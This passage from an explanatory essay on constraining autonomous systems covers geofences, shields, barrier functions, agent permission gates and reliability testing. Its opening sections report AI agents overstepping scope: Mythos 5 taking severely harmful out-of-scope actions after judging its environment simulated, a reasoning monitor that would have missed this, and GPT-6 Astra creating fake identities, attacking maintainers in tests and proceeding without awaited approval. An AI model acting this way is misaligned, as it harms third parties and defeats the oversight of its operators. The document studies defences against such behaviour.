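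A third possibility, that the task distorted the classification, fits better. The culling machine would have the same fault if its pest scores rose whenever it fell behind its quota. A better camera would not help, because the machine already had the evidence. A second classifier without access to the quota might help, and the copies of Mythos 5 that judged each result separately worked in roughly this way. But the second opinion has to be independent of the agent's own account. Anthropic found that a monitor that read Mythos 5's reasoning would have missed the incident, because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated.

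These experiments have weaknesses. Most of them continued from transcripts in which the model had already begun to misbehave, and a model may simply continue that pattern. Language models also graded most of the results, and Anthropic was investigating its own product. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, initially eight weeks long, with access to the transcripts and Anthropic's staff. AISI also intended to have METR review its case.

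### Newer models

Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 case as a simulation in which the only solution was outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. The newer models did so only after writing, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the 30% doesn't measure how they would treat a target they believed was real.

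OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra stays within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. However, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, OpenAI's documentation also describes independent evaluations in which Astra created fake identities and attempted simulated attacks on the maintainers of open-source projects.

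Both sets of results could be right, because a model may overstep less in ordinary coding and still overstep in a difficult hacking exercise. Socket describes Astra as far more skilled at hacking than Sol, so an attack Astra attempts may be more likely to succeed.

Socket adds that Astra sometimes asked for permission and then continued without a person's approval. AuthorizationBench found that agents overstepped less often when they consulted the user, but asking protects the user only if the agent waits for the answer.

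### Wording that survives a false belief

Anthropic now asks its testing partners to write boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet." This instruction applies whatever the agent finds. "You do not have internet access" is a claim about the environment. If the agent then finds an open connection, it has to reconcile the two, and it may conclude that the internet is fake. Similarly, an operator who writes "this folder contains only temporary files" hasn't told the agent what to do with a file that isn't temporary.

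Partners must also list the targets, the permitted actions and the network boundaries in every prompt. Each part covers a different gap. A list of exact network addresses would have excluded the real company that shared a name with the fictional one. Such a list would not have been enough at AISI, where the prompt identified the networks to attack but left the agents to decide what else they could do online.

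Even a clear instruction can lose its effect during a long task. Anthropic inserted a reminder into the Mythos 5 transcript, shortly before harmful actions, that only the systems named in the task were in scope:

| Position of the reminder | Reruns in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| Immediately before its next turn | 90% |
| One turn earlier | 55% |
| Two turns earlier | 45% |
| Three turns earlier | 40% |
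| No reminder | 0% |

The model had already committed to a plan in these reruns, so a scope stated at the very beginning might hold better. But the runs behind the four incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours, and the Mythos 5 run had more than 1,800 actions. An operator can easily have the software repeat the scope before every turn, but in this experiment a reminder placed there still failed one time in ten.

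## Checks outside the system that decides

A reminder of the scope is only text, which the model can read and still act against. A gate works outside the model, so it can stop a forbidden command regardless of how the model arrived at it.

### What a gate needs

Suppose the culling machine's trigger runs through a small second computer that holds a map of the permit area and blocks any shot outside it. This computer has no quota, so no bonus for the 120th kill can outweigh its rule. Its program only compares a position with a map, so engineers can test it very thoroughly, whereas nobody can check how a large trained network responds to every possible input.

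The gate needs the full command, a rule to check it against, and the facts the rule depends on. It also needs a safe alternative to the command, because doing nothing is sometimes dangerous. No command may reach the trigger without passing through the gate.

The facts the gate checks should come from a source that the deciding part doesn't use. A gate that relied on the culling machine's own wrong position would have approved the shot beyond the fence. The facts must also still be true when the machine acts. An animal can cross the boundary after the check but before the shot, so the gate should check as late as it can. Computer security has the same problem. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviews 39 papers and gives this gap between check and action its own category.

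### Interlocks and geofences

An interlock makes an action physically depend on a condition. For example, when someone opens the door of an industrial robot's cage, a switch cuts the power to the arm. The switch doesn't have to recognise a person or predict where the arm will go. Because it detects only whether the door is open, it also stops the arm when no one is in danger.

A geofence is a boundary on a map that a machine may not cross or act beyond. It needs a margin for errors in the measured position. Suppose these errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 metres, and the machine travels 2 metres while stopping. If the gate stops it 11 metres inside the real fence, it has about a 0.1% chance of ending up outside. This margin puts about 4% of the land out of reach on a plot one kilometre square, and 39% on a plot 100 metres square. The margin covers only ordinary errors,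 and would not help if the receiver failed and gave a position fifty metres off. For a machine that shoots, the gate must also check the target's position, for which it needs the direction and range of the shot.

### A simple controller in reserve

The Simplex architecture lets engineers use a controller that they can't fully verify. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes its parts. A complex controller does the work, a monitor watches for an approaching violation, a backup controller continuously computes a safe response, and a switch decides which of the two commands reaches the machine. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance* (2022) expresses the switch as a rule:

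command carried out = the desired command, if the predicted next state is safe; otherwise the backup command.

The safe states are those from which the backup can still prevent the harm. A car one metre from a wall at full speed hasn't hit anything yet, but it is already in an unsafe state because no backup can prevent the crash.

In the usual form of Simplex, engineers verify the monitor, the backup and the switch, but not the complex controller. But some of the best backups are also hard to verify. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces verifying the backup with a check during operation. At each step, the backup proposes a sequence of commands meant to keep the machine safe, starting from its next position. If the sequence passes the check, the machine carries out the complex controller's command and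 stores the sequence. If not, it follows the last sequence that passed. Mehmood and colleagues proved that this method is safe and used it to prevent collisions in simulated groups of F-16 aircraft whose neural-network controllers sometimes gave unsafe commands. The proof holds for real aircraft only if they behave like the model used in the check.

### Shields

A shield enforces the prohibitions from an earlier section from outside the part of the system that makes decisions. That part is usually trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes two places to put a shield. A shield placed before the learner gives it a list of safe actions to choose from. A shield placed after the learner replaces the action it chooses only if that action is unsafe.

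*Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) defines the shield as a function S(s, a), which equals 1 if action a is safe in state s and 0 if it isn't. If the learner would choose a with probability π(a | s), the shielded probability is

π(a | s) × S(s, a) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the culling machine would fire with probability 0.6, move on with 0.3 and wait with 0.1. If the shield blocks firing, the machine moves on with probability 0.75 and waits with 0.25. If the shield blocks everything, a default policy takes over.

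A check that looks only one step ahead may come too late, as it does for the car near the wall. The shield in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) estimates the risk over the next k steps and blocks an action if it is too risky compared with the safest action available. The shield therefore always allows the safest action, which avoids the drone's problem of having no permitted action, though that action may still be quite dangerous.

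When a machine keeps learning behind a shield, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises training it on the action carried out instead of the one it proposed. Otherwise, when the shield replaces firing with holding fire, the machine would attribute the good results to firing. A shield needs a model of the surroundings, and if that model is inaccurate, the shield can block the best safe action.

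### Braking before a line

A control barrier function corrects a command gradually instead of blocking it. The designer writes a function h of the machine's state that is zero or more in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The gate then allows only commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −γh,

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and γ is a positive constant. Well inside the safe region, h may fall quickly. The closer it gets to zero, the more slowly it may fall, and at zero it may not fall at all. A system that starts in the safe region and always satisfies the condition therefore stays there.

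Take a vehicle that must stop before a line. It is d metres from the line, moves towards it at speed v and can brake at up to b metres per second squared. Its shortest stopping distance is v²/(2b), so a suitable function is

h = d − v²/(2b).

If the vehicle accelerates at a, the distance shrinks at rate v and the speed changes at rate a, which gives dh/dt = −v − va/b. Putting this into the condition and solving for a gives

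a ≤ b(γh/v − 1).

With a speed of 10 metres per second, b = 5 and γ = 0.5, the gate sets these limits:

| Distance to the line | h | Highest acceleration allowed (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 40 | 5 |
| 30 m | 20 | 0 |
| 20 m | 10 | −2.5 |
| 10 m | 0 | −5 (full braking) |

If the command from the driver or program is below the limit, the gate passes it unchanged. Otherwise it substitutes the closest permitted value, as in the safety filters of *On the Safety of Connected Cruise Control* (2023). A Simplex switch would intervene later and then brake fully. A larger γ makes the barrier function behave more like the switch, while a smaller γ slows the vehicle earlier and takes more time.

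If the designer uses the distance alone, so that h = d, then dh/dt is −v, which doesn't contain the acceleration, and the gate can't distinguish a good acceleration command from a bad one. Including the stopping distance in h solves this, but the gate then needs a measurement of speed and an accurate value for the braking. If a wet road halves the braking to 2.5 metres per second squared, a vehicle 10 metres from the line at 10 metres per second will cross it at about 7 metres per second, even though the gate still calculates that h is zero and the vehicle can stop in time.

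*Control Barrier Functions* (2019) warns that noise and modelling errors can push a system out of its safe region. According to *Constrained Control of PDE Traffic Flow via Spatial Control Barrier Functions* (2025), the system then returns to the safe region, because the condition requires h to rise whenever it is negative. That return isn't guaranteed for the vehicle, because when h is negative the formula requires braking harder than b, which the brakes can't deliver.

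### Limits in the device driver

AI agents now operate physical equipment too, and some of the checks on them are in the equipment's own software. On 27 August 2026, Anthropic released a research preview of the Model Hardware Standard, according to CNA's *Anthropic unveils new framework allowing AI agents to operate physical devices*. The standard gives each device a driver that translates an agent's simple commands, such as "set temperature", for that device. Anthropic says users describe in plain language what the machine can do, and the driver turns this description into a reference file that includes the safety limits it will enforce. According to Strands Agents, an Amazon project that is adding support for the standard, devices also declare their interlocks and emergency stops.

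Limits on a robot arm's speed or a heater's temperature suit this arrangement because the device can measure both. Digital Trends' *Anthropic previews new standard to streamline AI-to-machine connections* reports that in a safety test at Carnegie Mellon University, the standard blocked six deliberately induced faults before any hardware moved. The result is encouraging, but the test was small, and a gate that missed one fault in ten would still catch all six more than half the time. At the biotechnology company Genentech, researchers had to explain to Claude that foam in a protein sample was a physical problem and not a software bug, a mistake that a speed limit would not have caught. People also have to write the limits, so a wrong maximum temperature could be enforced.

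Europe's Machinery Regulation will cover AI-based safety functions from 20 January 2027, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude*.

### Access limits for software agents

The oldest rule of this kind for software is least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975. Every program should have only the access it needs for its job. An agent that summarises reports needs only to read the folder they are in. If its account can't write to that folder, the agent can't delete a report, even if it infers that the user wants the report deleted.

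Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes several limits of this type. Claude Code can run in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can write only inside its working folder and has no network access by default. The sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%, because the agent no longer had to ask about actions that the sandbox confined. In another product, passwords stay outside the virtual machine where the agent's code runs.

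Many agents need some network access, which operators usually grant through an allow list of addresses. Anthropic now treats each entry as permission to do everything the service at that address can do. An operator who adds a service so that the agent can read from it may also permit uploads. The gate should therefore check the type of request and the account it uses, as well as the address.

Permission policies apply to single actions. Before an agent runs a command, the surrounding software looks for a matching rule that allows it, denies it or asks the user. The result can depend on the order in which the rules are checked. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask, then allow. Docker's *Permissions* gives the order as deny, allow, ask. Suppose an operator allows every command in a project folder but wants a prompt before any deletion. The agent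 has to ask before deleting under Claude Code's order, but under Docker's the general allow rule appears to apply first, and the deletion goes ahead. An operator who moved the policy unchanged from Claude Code to Docker could therefore lose the prompt.

Permissions can also outlast the task that justified them. Rashidi describes one system that issues permissions with a time limit and withdraws them as soon as the subtask ends, much as a time limit protected the civilian trucks from an out-of-date count. Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026) reports that, after the summer's incidents, several US banks restricted their own agents' credentials and access to critical systems, and isolated test environments from daily operations. According to one source, the banks also limit how long a whole agent can keep working, and plan how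 to keep operating without it if they have to shut it down. The sources are unnamed, and the report gives no evidence of how well these measures work.

Someone still has to write the policy correctly. Rashidi found that every enforcement mechanism in the 39 papers assumes an honest policy author and that none deals with mistakes in the policy. The operator who wrote "cull 120" when he meant "at most 120" could just as easily draw the geofence around the wrong valley, and the gate would enforce that boundary.

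### What a gate cannot measure

A geofence works well because a receiver can measure position. A gate that must protect a species has to recognise it, and so has a classifier's errors of its own. If f is the first classifier's false-positive rate, the share of protected animals that get past both is

f × P(the gate is wrong, given that the first classifier was wrong).

Suppose the gate has its own heat camera, which mistakes 10% of protected animals for pests. If its errors are independent of the first camera's, the expected deaths on the first pass fall from nine to 0.9. But an animal that looks like a pest in ordinary light may also have a pest's size and warmth. If the heat camera misjudges 60% of the animals that the first camera misjudged, the expected deaths fall only to 5.4. A supplier who tests each camera separately can't tell the operator which figure to expect.

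Gates also leave out things they could measure. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that existing safety filters for self-driving cars mainly check for collisions, road boundaries and feasible manoeuvres. A car could pass these checks while driving into a restricted area. The framework adds checks on restricted areas, required checkpoints and the remaining budget.

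For software agents, the user's intent is the hard thing to measure. A gate can easily detect that a command deletes a file, but not whether the user still needs it. Least privilege doesn't help if the task requires some deletions. In his review, Rashidi found no access-control paper that addresses well-meant but out-of-scope actions, the kind that Qu and colleagues measured.

A second language model can serve as the gate. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a model that reviews risky commands before they run. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to approve a dangerous command. This would have helped with Mythos 5, whose written reasoning would have misled a monitor. In Anthropic's tests, adding the explanations and the results of earlier commands also made the gate worse at catching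 overreach.

This gate blocked 0.4% of 10,000 harmless real commands and missed 17% of 52 real commands that went beyond what the user wanted. Because only 52 commands were in the second group, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the gate identified the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. A request to "clean up" some work, for instance, doesn't authorise every drastic way of doing it.

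### A person as the gate

People seem well suited to judging what a user wants, especially when they are the user, but they still make mistakes when approving a system's actions. Their error rate depends heavily on how often the system asks. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of these prompts are probably for harmless actions, so the figure doesn't show how many dangerous ones users approve.

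Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, a decline known as approval fatigue.

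Using both gates together would have added very little. The testers caught only six commands that auto mode let through, so the two would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%) and missed 110.

The company was testing its own product. The testers were also not working on their own code, so they may have cared less about the consequences than real users do. But that makes it harder to explain fatigue within a session, since the stakes were the same throughout. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and another model graded the harm.

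Automation bias, like fatigue, can lead people to approve bad actions. It is the tendency to rely on a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. In a simulated flight task in 1999, Linda Skitka and colleagues found that people with an imperfect automated aid missed more of the events it failed to report than people with no aid did. Those with the aid also followed some of its wrong recommendations, though their other instruments contradicted them. The Patriot crews of 2003 faced the same problem.

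The type of request may also affect how carefully people review it. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject plans for bad design rather than safety, but they are evidently reading them. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. That advice is consistent with the test results if such reviews are rare and careful.

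### Rules that users write in advance

If constant prompts wear people down, letting them decide in advance what an assistant may do might help. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this on 113 people with no professional software background. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and banking. The assistant attempted 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, and the other seven went beyond those tasks, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages.

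One group of participants approved or denied every action. In a second group, a model let some actions through and sent the rest, including all seven overreaching ones, to the participant. A third group wrote a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

| | Every action approved by hand | Model sorts first | Rules set in advance |
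|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Overreaching actions approved when prompted | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The people with their own rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than those who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The 14.5-point gap from the second group was not reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The rules reduced the number of prompts but did not reliably save time. Participants in all three groups still reported a high sense of control.

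Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", which postponed the decision until the assistant tried to act. Participants then approved most of the actions it proposed. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went through, participants had approved 133, and only 15 ran under an "allow" rule. The missed opportunity was clearest for private information, where every action in the simulation was overreach. A "never" rule would have blocked them all without blocking any acceptable action, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask".

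These participants had less protection because they approved prompts more readily, not because their rules were especially weak. If they had approved the same share of prompts as the first group, they would have blocked about 61% of the overreach, slightly more than that group did. Perhaps writing rules made them feel that the dangerous cases were already covered, but the study can't establish this. Yan also added participants to the third group after random assignment had ended, although the result was similar without them.

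"Overreach" here means an action beyond the assigned task, and a user may reasonably welcome some of these. All 31 people in the third group who were asked about a call to the airport to confirm a flight approved it. Other approvals are harder to defend. In 56 cases, participants with an "ask" rule faced an action they had earlier said the assistant should never take, and in 24 of those cases they approved it. Nothing real was at stake, so people might guard their own bank records more carefully.

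Yan also tested whether a language model could sort real software tools into categories for such rules. A "never" rule that relied on this sorting failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have stopped and blocked 4% that it should have allowed. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced the missed tools to 11% but raised the share of unnecessary interruptions to 7%. Yan concludes that this sorting is not reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own.

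### The cost of blocking too much

Every gate blocks some legitimate commands, and the rarer dangerous commands are, the larger the share of blocks that are mistakes. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous and auto mode's measured error rates apply. For every 1,000 commands, the gate would block on average about four harmless ones and 0.83 dangerous ones, so roughly five blocks in six would be mistakes. The gate is still worth having if a dangerous command does more than about five times the damage of a mistaken block. Deleting a live database far exceeds that threshold when a mistaken block only forces a retry.

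Anthropic tries to reduce the disruption that mistaken blocks cause. When auto mode blocks a command, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, a person takes over. Without that limit, a persistent agent could keep trying until auto mode approved a command it should have blocked.

People also block legitimate work. In Yan's study, participants who approved every action completed 94.1% of the required actions, compared with 96.9% for those whose prompts a model had sorted first. People also tend to switch off gates that interrupt them too often. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts bypassed, and nearly half of its active command-line users have written rules broad enough to allow almost any command. A stricter gate can therefore protect less than a milder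 one that people leave on.

In some systems, wrongly blocking an action is also dangerous. A gate that made a Patriot battery hold fire until it had a second source of identification might have saved the Tornado's crew. But if the object on the radar had been a missile, the same delay could have let it kill the people the battery was defending.

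## Testing a specification for deployment

A gate also enforces its author's mistakes, so the operator of the culling machine needs a better specification than "cull 120", and then evidence that the machine follows it.

### A specification for the culling machine

Suppose the 100 pests and 900 look-alikes live on a fenced plot one kilometre square. Without limits, the machine killed 95 pests and 9 look-alikes on its first pass. The last column shows how many of those 95 pests would survive an average first pass under each line.

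| Line | Wording | Point of failure it addresses | Pests missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target rule | Kill only the pest species. Everything else is forbidden, including anything unidentified. | Limit | None |
| Allow list | The pest species is the only entry, and the classifier has a "none of these" category. | Classifier | None, unless a second pest species arrives |
| Area and hours | At least 11 metres inside the fence, dusk to dawn, May to September. | Facts on which permission depends | 9.5 |
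| Ceiling | No quota. At most 100 shots in all and ten a night. | Objective and limit | None, if there really are 100 pests |
| Stopping rule | Stop when precision over the last 20 checked carcasses falls below 95%. | Objective and classifier | None on most first passes |
| Abstention band | Fire at a score of 0.99 or more. Between 0.70 and 0.99, hold fire and save a photograph. Below that, move on. | Classifier | 13.5 |
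| Gate | A separate computer with its own map, position receiver, clock, shot counter and heat camera must approve each shot. | Missing gate | 3.6 |
| Record | Store the image, score, position, time and gate result for every shot fired or held. | All five, after the event | None |
| Named person | Only the reserve's manager may change any line, and only in writing. | Objective and limit | Any that escape while the manager decides |

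These losses depend on invented figures. The 11-metre margin from the last section puts about 4% of the plot out of reach, and one in 16 of the remaining pests comes out only by day. The higher threshold cuts the detection rate from 95% to 80% and the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.2%. The heat camera rejects 5% of the pests and 40% of the look-alikes that the classifier mistook for pests. With all the lines in force, the first pass kills about 68 pests and one look-alike.

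The operator misses 27 pests on that pass to save eight look-alikes, but many of the 27 will die later. If errors on successive passes are independent, a second pass brings the total killed to about 85 pests and two look-alikes. The ten pests outside the permitted area and hours are a more lasting problem. If the aim is eradication, someone has to trap them before they breed.

If the nightly ceiling is ten shots and a ranger examines the carcasses every morning, at most ten animals can die before a person notices that something is wrong. Loading only ten cartridges each evening enforces this ceiling even if the shot counter fails.

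The stopping rule halts the cull at the second protected animal among 20 carcasses, which is a precision of 90%. The rule is needed because precision falls as the pests run out, here to about 80% on the third pass. A machine that works exactly as designed still has about a 15% chance of triggering the rule by chance on its first pass, so a stop should lead to a review before anyone abandons the cull.

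Medical researchers write similar rules. *Efficacy and safety of venous angioplasty of the extracranial veins*, the protocol for a trial of a multiple sclerosis treatment, requires investigators to consider stopping once there is a 90% probability that more than 4% of patients will suffer serious harm. That threshold is reached at two serious events among the first 27 patients (7%), or ten among 177 (less than 6%). The rule allows a higher rate at first because a few early events could be due to chance. The machine's rule uses only the last 20 carcasses, so it responds quickly to a change but could miss a precision that stays slightly too low for months. An operator could use both kinds of rule.

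### What an error-free trial shows

The specification assumes error rates that somebody has to measure. Suppose each encounter with a protected animal has a chance p of ending in a wrongful kill, and the encounters are independent. The chance of n encounters without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that would still give an error-free trial 5% of the time, set

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

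Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

The rule of three gives 3/n as a 95% upper bound on the error rate after n error-free trials. For 99% confidence, the bound is 4.6/n.

Showing that the error rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 error-free encounters with protected animals. If machines on many islands have a million such encounters a year, an error rate of 1 in 10,000 would still mean 100 wrongful kills a year.

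Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that the 95% means a system with an error rate above the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of passing. It is easy to misread as a 95% probability that the error rate is below the bound.

The test is also hard to pass. A machine with a true error rate of 1 in 10,000 has only a 5% chance of completing 30,000 encounters without an error. To have a 90% chance, it needs a true rate of about 1 in 285,000. If one error occurs, the trial has to grow to about 47,000 encounters to support the same claim.

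A count of errors also includes only those that someone finds. The ranger's count, for example, would omit a wounded look-alike that dies in its burrow. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises that when researchers report no harm, reviewers should ask how thoroughly they looked for it.

Testing alone is an impractical way to show that a failure rate is very low. Zhao and colleagues consider a target for self-driving cars of one fatal event in ten billion miles. By the rule of three, showing that cars meet this target would take 30 billion miles without a fatal event, and Waymo had driven just over 20 million miles when the paper was written.

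They reduce the burden by adding what assessors already know, for example from verifying a simple safety system. An assessor can rarely give a probability for every possible error rate, so their method, conservative Bayesian inference, asks for less. The assessor states a confidence θ that the rate is below some ambitious target ε. The method then considers every set of beliefs that fits this statement and uses the least favourable one. After n error-free trials, the confidence that the rate is at most p is about

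1 / (1 + ((1 − θ)/θ) × e^(−n(p − ε))).

Suppose an assessor is 80% confident before testing that the culling machine's error rate is below 1 in 100,000. About 17,000 error-free encounters then give 95% confidence that it is below 1 in 10,000. An assessor who starts at 50% needs about 33,000. The starting confidence makes a large difference, so it needs its own justification. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on how many similar systems, verified in a similar way, turned out to be free of dangerous faults.

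### Trials that are alike

The rule of three assumes independent trials. Suppose testers reach 30,000 encounters by filming 300 look-alikes 100 times each. Because errors on the same animal tend to repeat, the later films of each one add little information. With a correlation ρ between results for the same animal, the trial is worth roughly

30,000 / (1 + 99ρ)

independent encounters. A correlation of 0.1 reduces it to about 2,750, which raises the upper bound from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 900. If errors depend entirely on the animal, the trial is worth only 300 encounters, and the bound is 1 in 100.

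Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, extend the conservative method to trials like these. They note that software failures often come in clusters, as when a car enters difficult conditions and makes several mistakes in a row. They also find, surprisingly, that a run with no failures sometimes justifies less confidence than a run with a few. A likely reason is that scattered failures are evidence that the trials are independent, while a run with no failures may mean only that the system has not yet met the conditions in which it fails.

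Random encounters also include few rare animals. Suppose the classifier mistakes a rare species for the pest half the time, and one encounter in 50,000 is with that species. A random trial of 30,000 encounters has a 55% chance of not including the species at all. But in a year with a million encounters, the machines would meet about 20 of these animals and kill about ten, perhaps a large part of the population.

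Testers therefore have to look for rare look-alikes deliberately, for example in zoos or with trapped animals. The rule of three applies to each group separately, so 300 independent error-free encounters with a rare species would put the error rate for that species below 1%. To estimate the overall error rate, testers have to weight each group's rate by how often the machine meets that group, rather than simply pool all the encounters.

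### When the conditions change

Engineers call the conditions a system is designed for its operational design domain. For the culling machine, the specification's line on area and hours describes most of this domain. Test results support claims only about the conditions tested, including how often each situation occurred. The machine's conditions therefore change as the pests run out, even if it stays inside the fence and keeps to its hours.

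In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) calculate how much evidence from one season is worth in the next. In their invented example, a self-driving car completes its winter driving without failure, then drives unchanged in the same city in summer. Difficult scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, so the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. Even so, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones. With 200 failure-free summer scenarios, adding the 1,000 winter ones raises confidence in the safety claim from 84% to 90%.

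That calculation concerns a move to easier conditions. An operator who tested the culling machine in summer could not use the same argument to justify running it in winter, when the look-alikes may have different coats. The same is true of a new island, which may have different look-alikes and fewer pests. For an AI agent, the prompt is one of the conditions, so a test whose prompt states the scope is weak evidence about a deployment whose prompt omits it.

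A software update can weaken the evidence even more. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), test results support a reliability claim only if the testers used the same version of the software. A retrained classifier may make fewer errors overall but start to misidentify an animal that the old one always recognised. Bate (2014), in *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change*, proposes labelling each piece of evidence with its version and the inputs that produced it, so that a program can find what an update affects. Engineers can also run the images stored in the culling machine's record through the new classifier overnight, although this won't show how the classifier handles scenes that the machine never photographed.

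### Standards and their limits

Older safety standards for cars, such as ISO 26262, mainly cover parts that fail. The culling machine killed look-alikes even though every part worked as its data sheet specified. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), or ISO 21448, covers this kind of hazard, which can arise when a specification is incomplete or when a part works as built but not well enough. The 2022 edition is still current, and a second edition was at the working-draft stage in July 2026, according to ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2026).

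Developers who follow this approach look for situations that trigger dangerous behaviour, correct the system, add the situations to a catalogue and search again. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, object that there may be too many rare situations to find them all. Suppose 50 kinds of dangerous situation each occur once in 100 million miles. After recording 100 million miles, developers would expect to have missed about 18 of them, and the cars would meet one of these every five or six million miles. Koopman and Wagner do not dismiss the search, but point out that the standard also provides for monitoring after release, which can find situations that testing missed.

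UL 4600 is an American standard for vehicles and other machines that operate without human supervision. Its third edition, from March 2023, added self-driving trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). UL says the standard also covers agricultural machines and light drones, so it could apply to a culling machine. The standard calls for the developer to provide a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment.

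UL 4600 also calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements tied to the claims in the safety case. Some, such as the number of near misses, can reveal a problem before anyone is hurt. Koopman and Wagner note that near misses work best as an indicator when they are much more common than accidents. On the culling machine, a near miss might be a look-alike that the classifier approved and the gate saved. But the gate saves only two of every five such animals, so there would be fewer near misses than deaths. A better indicator is the number of look-alikes with scores between 0.90 and 0.99, which rangers can count from the stored photographs.

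### Releasing a system in stages

Developers want evidence of safety before they allow large-scale use, but only large-scale use can provide enough of it, so many start small. By early 2026 Waymo had opened its robotaxi service to the public in ten US cities and planned to start in London later in the year, according to *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Boyd and colleagues, 2026).

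Rangers could first run the culling machine with its trigger disconnected, as they do with new Felixers, so that mistakes do no harm. A ranger could then approve each shot, and the machine would fire unattended only later. The operator could size these later stages using the rule of three. After n error-free encounters, the error rate is probably no more than 3/n, so a further m encounters should bring at most 3m/n errors on average. To keep that figure at one, each stage can be a third as large as all the earlier encounters combined. Starting from 1,000 error-free encounters, the operator would need 12 stages to pass 30,000. The operator would have to use smaller stages after an error, and might have to start again after a major software update.

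Staged release exposes people, or protected animals, to a system that nobody has shown to be safe. Koopman and Wagner argue that waiting for proof could mean waiting forever, while human drivers continue to kill people. They require the developer to test as much as is practicable, expect the system to be safe before releasing it, and investigate every incident and near miss without waiting for deaths to show a trend. They also reject later updates as an excuse for poor initial quality. Their argument depends on the developer keeping these promises after release, when stopping costs the most money. A regulator or an independent auditor with the power to halt the next stage would make the promises more credible.

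### Auditing past actions

An audit can show whether the evidence from each stage is sound. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, say that a log of a car's safety monitor should store the inputs, software version and driving conditions for each decision. A reviewer then works out the right decision without relying on the monitor's own score.

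It is difficult to judge whether a monitor was right to intervene. If a car brakes and nothing happens, the braking may have prevented a crash or been unnecessary, so the reviewer has to reconstruct what would have happened without it. With the culling machine, rangers can examine the carcass to tell whether a shot was right, but an animal that the machine spared has walked away. They therefore need to review a random sample of the held shots as well, or they won't know how many pests escape because of the abstention band.

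Salako and Muhammad also found that logs that record failures but not their types can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. On the island, for example, "four errors" could mean that four pests escaped or that four look-alikes were killed.

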